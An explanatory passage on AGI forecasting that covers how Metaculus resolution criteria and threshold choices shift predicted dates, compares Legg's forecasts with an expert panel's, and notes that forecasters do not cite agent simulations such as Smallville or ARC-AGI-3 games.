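Forecasting sites have to state in advance what will settle a question, and the details affect which systems qualify. Metaculus opened two questions about AGI in 2020. The harder one requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. A system that could do all office work would still fail if it couldn't assemble the car. The easier one's requirements include a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by a system trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. Language models can easily get the score, but most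 have probably been trained on far more exams than that, and their developers don't publish a list of the exams used.

### How a definition moves the date

Small changes to the threshold for AGI can shift a forecast by years, because the last few tasks may take longest. Suppose AI can already do 80% of the tasks on some list, and the remainder halves every year. It will reach 90% after one year, 99% after a little over four, and 99.9% after nearly eight. Three people could agree on all of this and still forecast AGI in 2027, 2031 and 2034 because they chose different thresholds. If the remaining tasks are harder than the earlier ones, the dates will be even further apart.

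Legg and the panel's median expert appear to disagree about how fast AI will improve, as well as about how to define AGI. Legg's forecast for minimal AGI is hard to compare with the panel's date of 2050, because the panel's standard is outperforming 90% of professionals, which is much harder than doing what most people can do. His forecast for full AGI is a better comparison. Full AGI must be capable of the greatest achievements of the human mind, which is at least as demanding as the panel's standard of performance, and his figures imply that it will arrive in the early 2030s. The panel adds conditions about price and availability, but these seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 15 years.

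### Whether any estimate rests on agent simulations

None of these forecasters cites Smallville, Project Sid or any other simulated society as a reason for a date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's software tasks. Hassabis points to agents that do useful work, and Legg revised his estimate after results in mathematics and physics.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to being an exception, because its games count as agent simulations. Brockman pointed to Astra's score on them when he said the AGI era had begun, but he gave more weight to Astra's use of real computers. Goldfeder and colleagues think exploration in simulation can take AI beyond human performance, and that world models can help it adapt quickly. They argue for a way to build such a system but don't predict when anyone will.
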